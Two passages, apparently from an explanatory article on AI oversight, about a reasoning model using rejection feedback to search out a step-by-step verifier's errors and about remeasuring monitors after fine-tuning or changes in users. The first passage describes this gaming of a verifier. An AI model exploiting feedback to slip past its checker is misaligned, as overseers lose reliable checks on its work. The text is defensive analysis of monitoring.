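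Limiting retries gives a verifier similar but only partial protection. If ten submissions all come from the original source, the chance that the verifier is wrong about at least one of them is at most ten times its error rate. But if the reasoner uses the feedback from each rejection to write the next chain, even the second submission may come from a different source. Developers could withhold the location of the error, but the reasoner would then lose the information that makes a step-by-step verifier useful.

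Limiting optimisation does not help with new users or model updates, because nobody is searching for the scorer's errors in those cases. Developers have to measure again to find those changes. Duan suggests remeasuring after every fine-tuning, starting with the probes most likely to fail. When developers could recheck only 30% of cases, a model that predicted failures from information available before the update found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in performance than simpler ways of choosing what to recheck. No similar event marks a change in users, so developers have to keep checking random samples of the episodes that the monitor passed.
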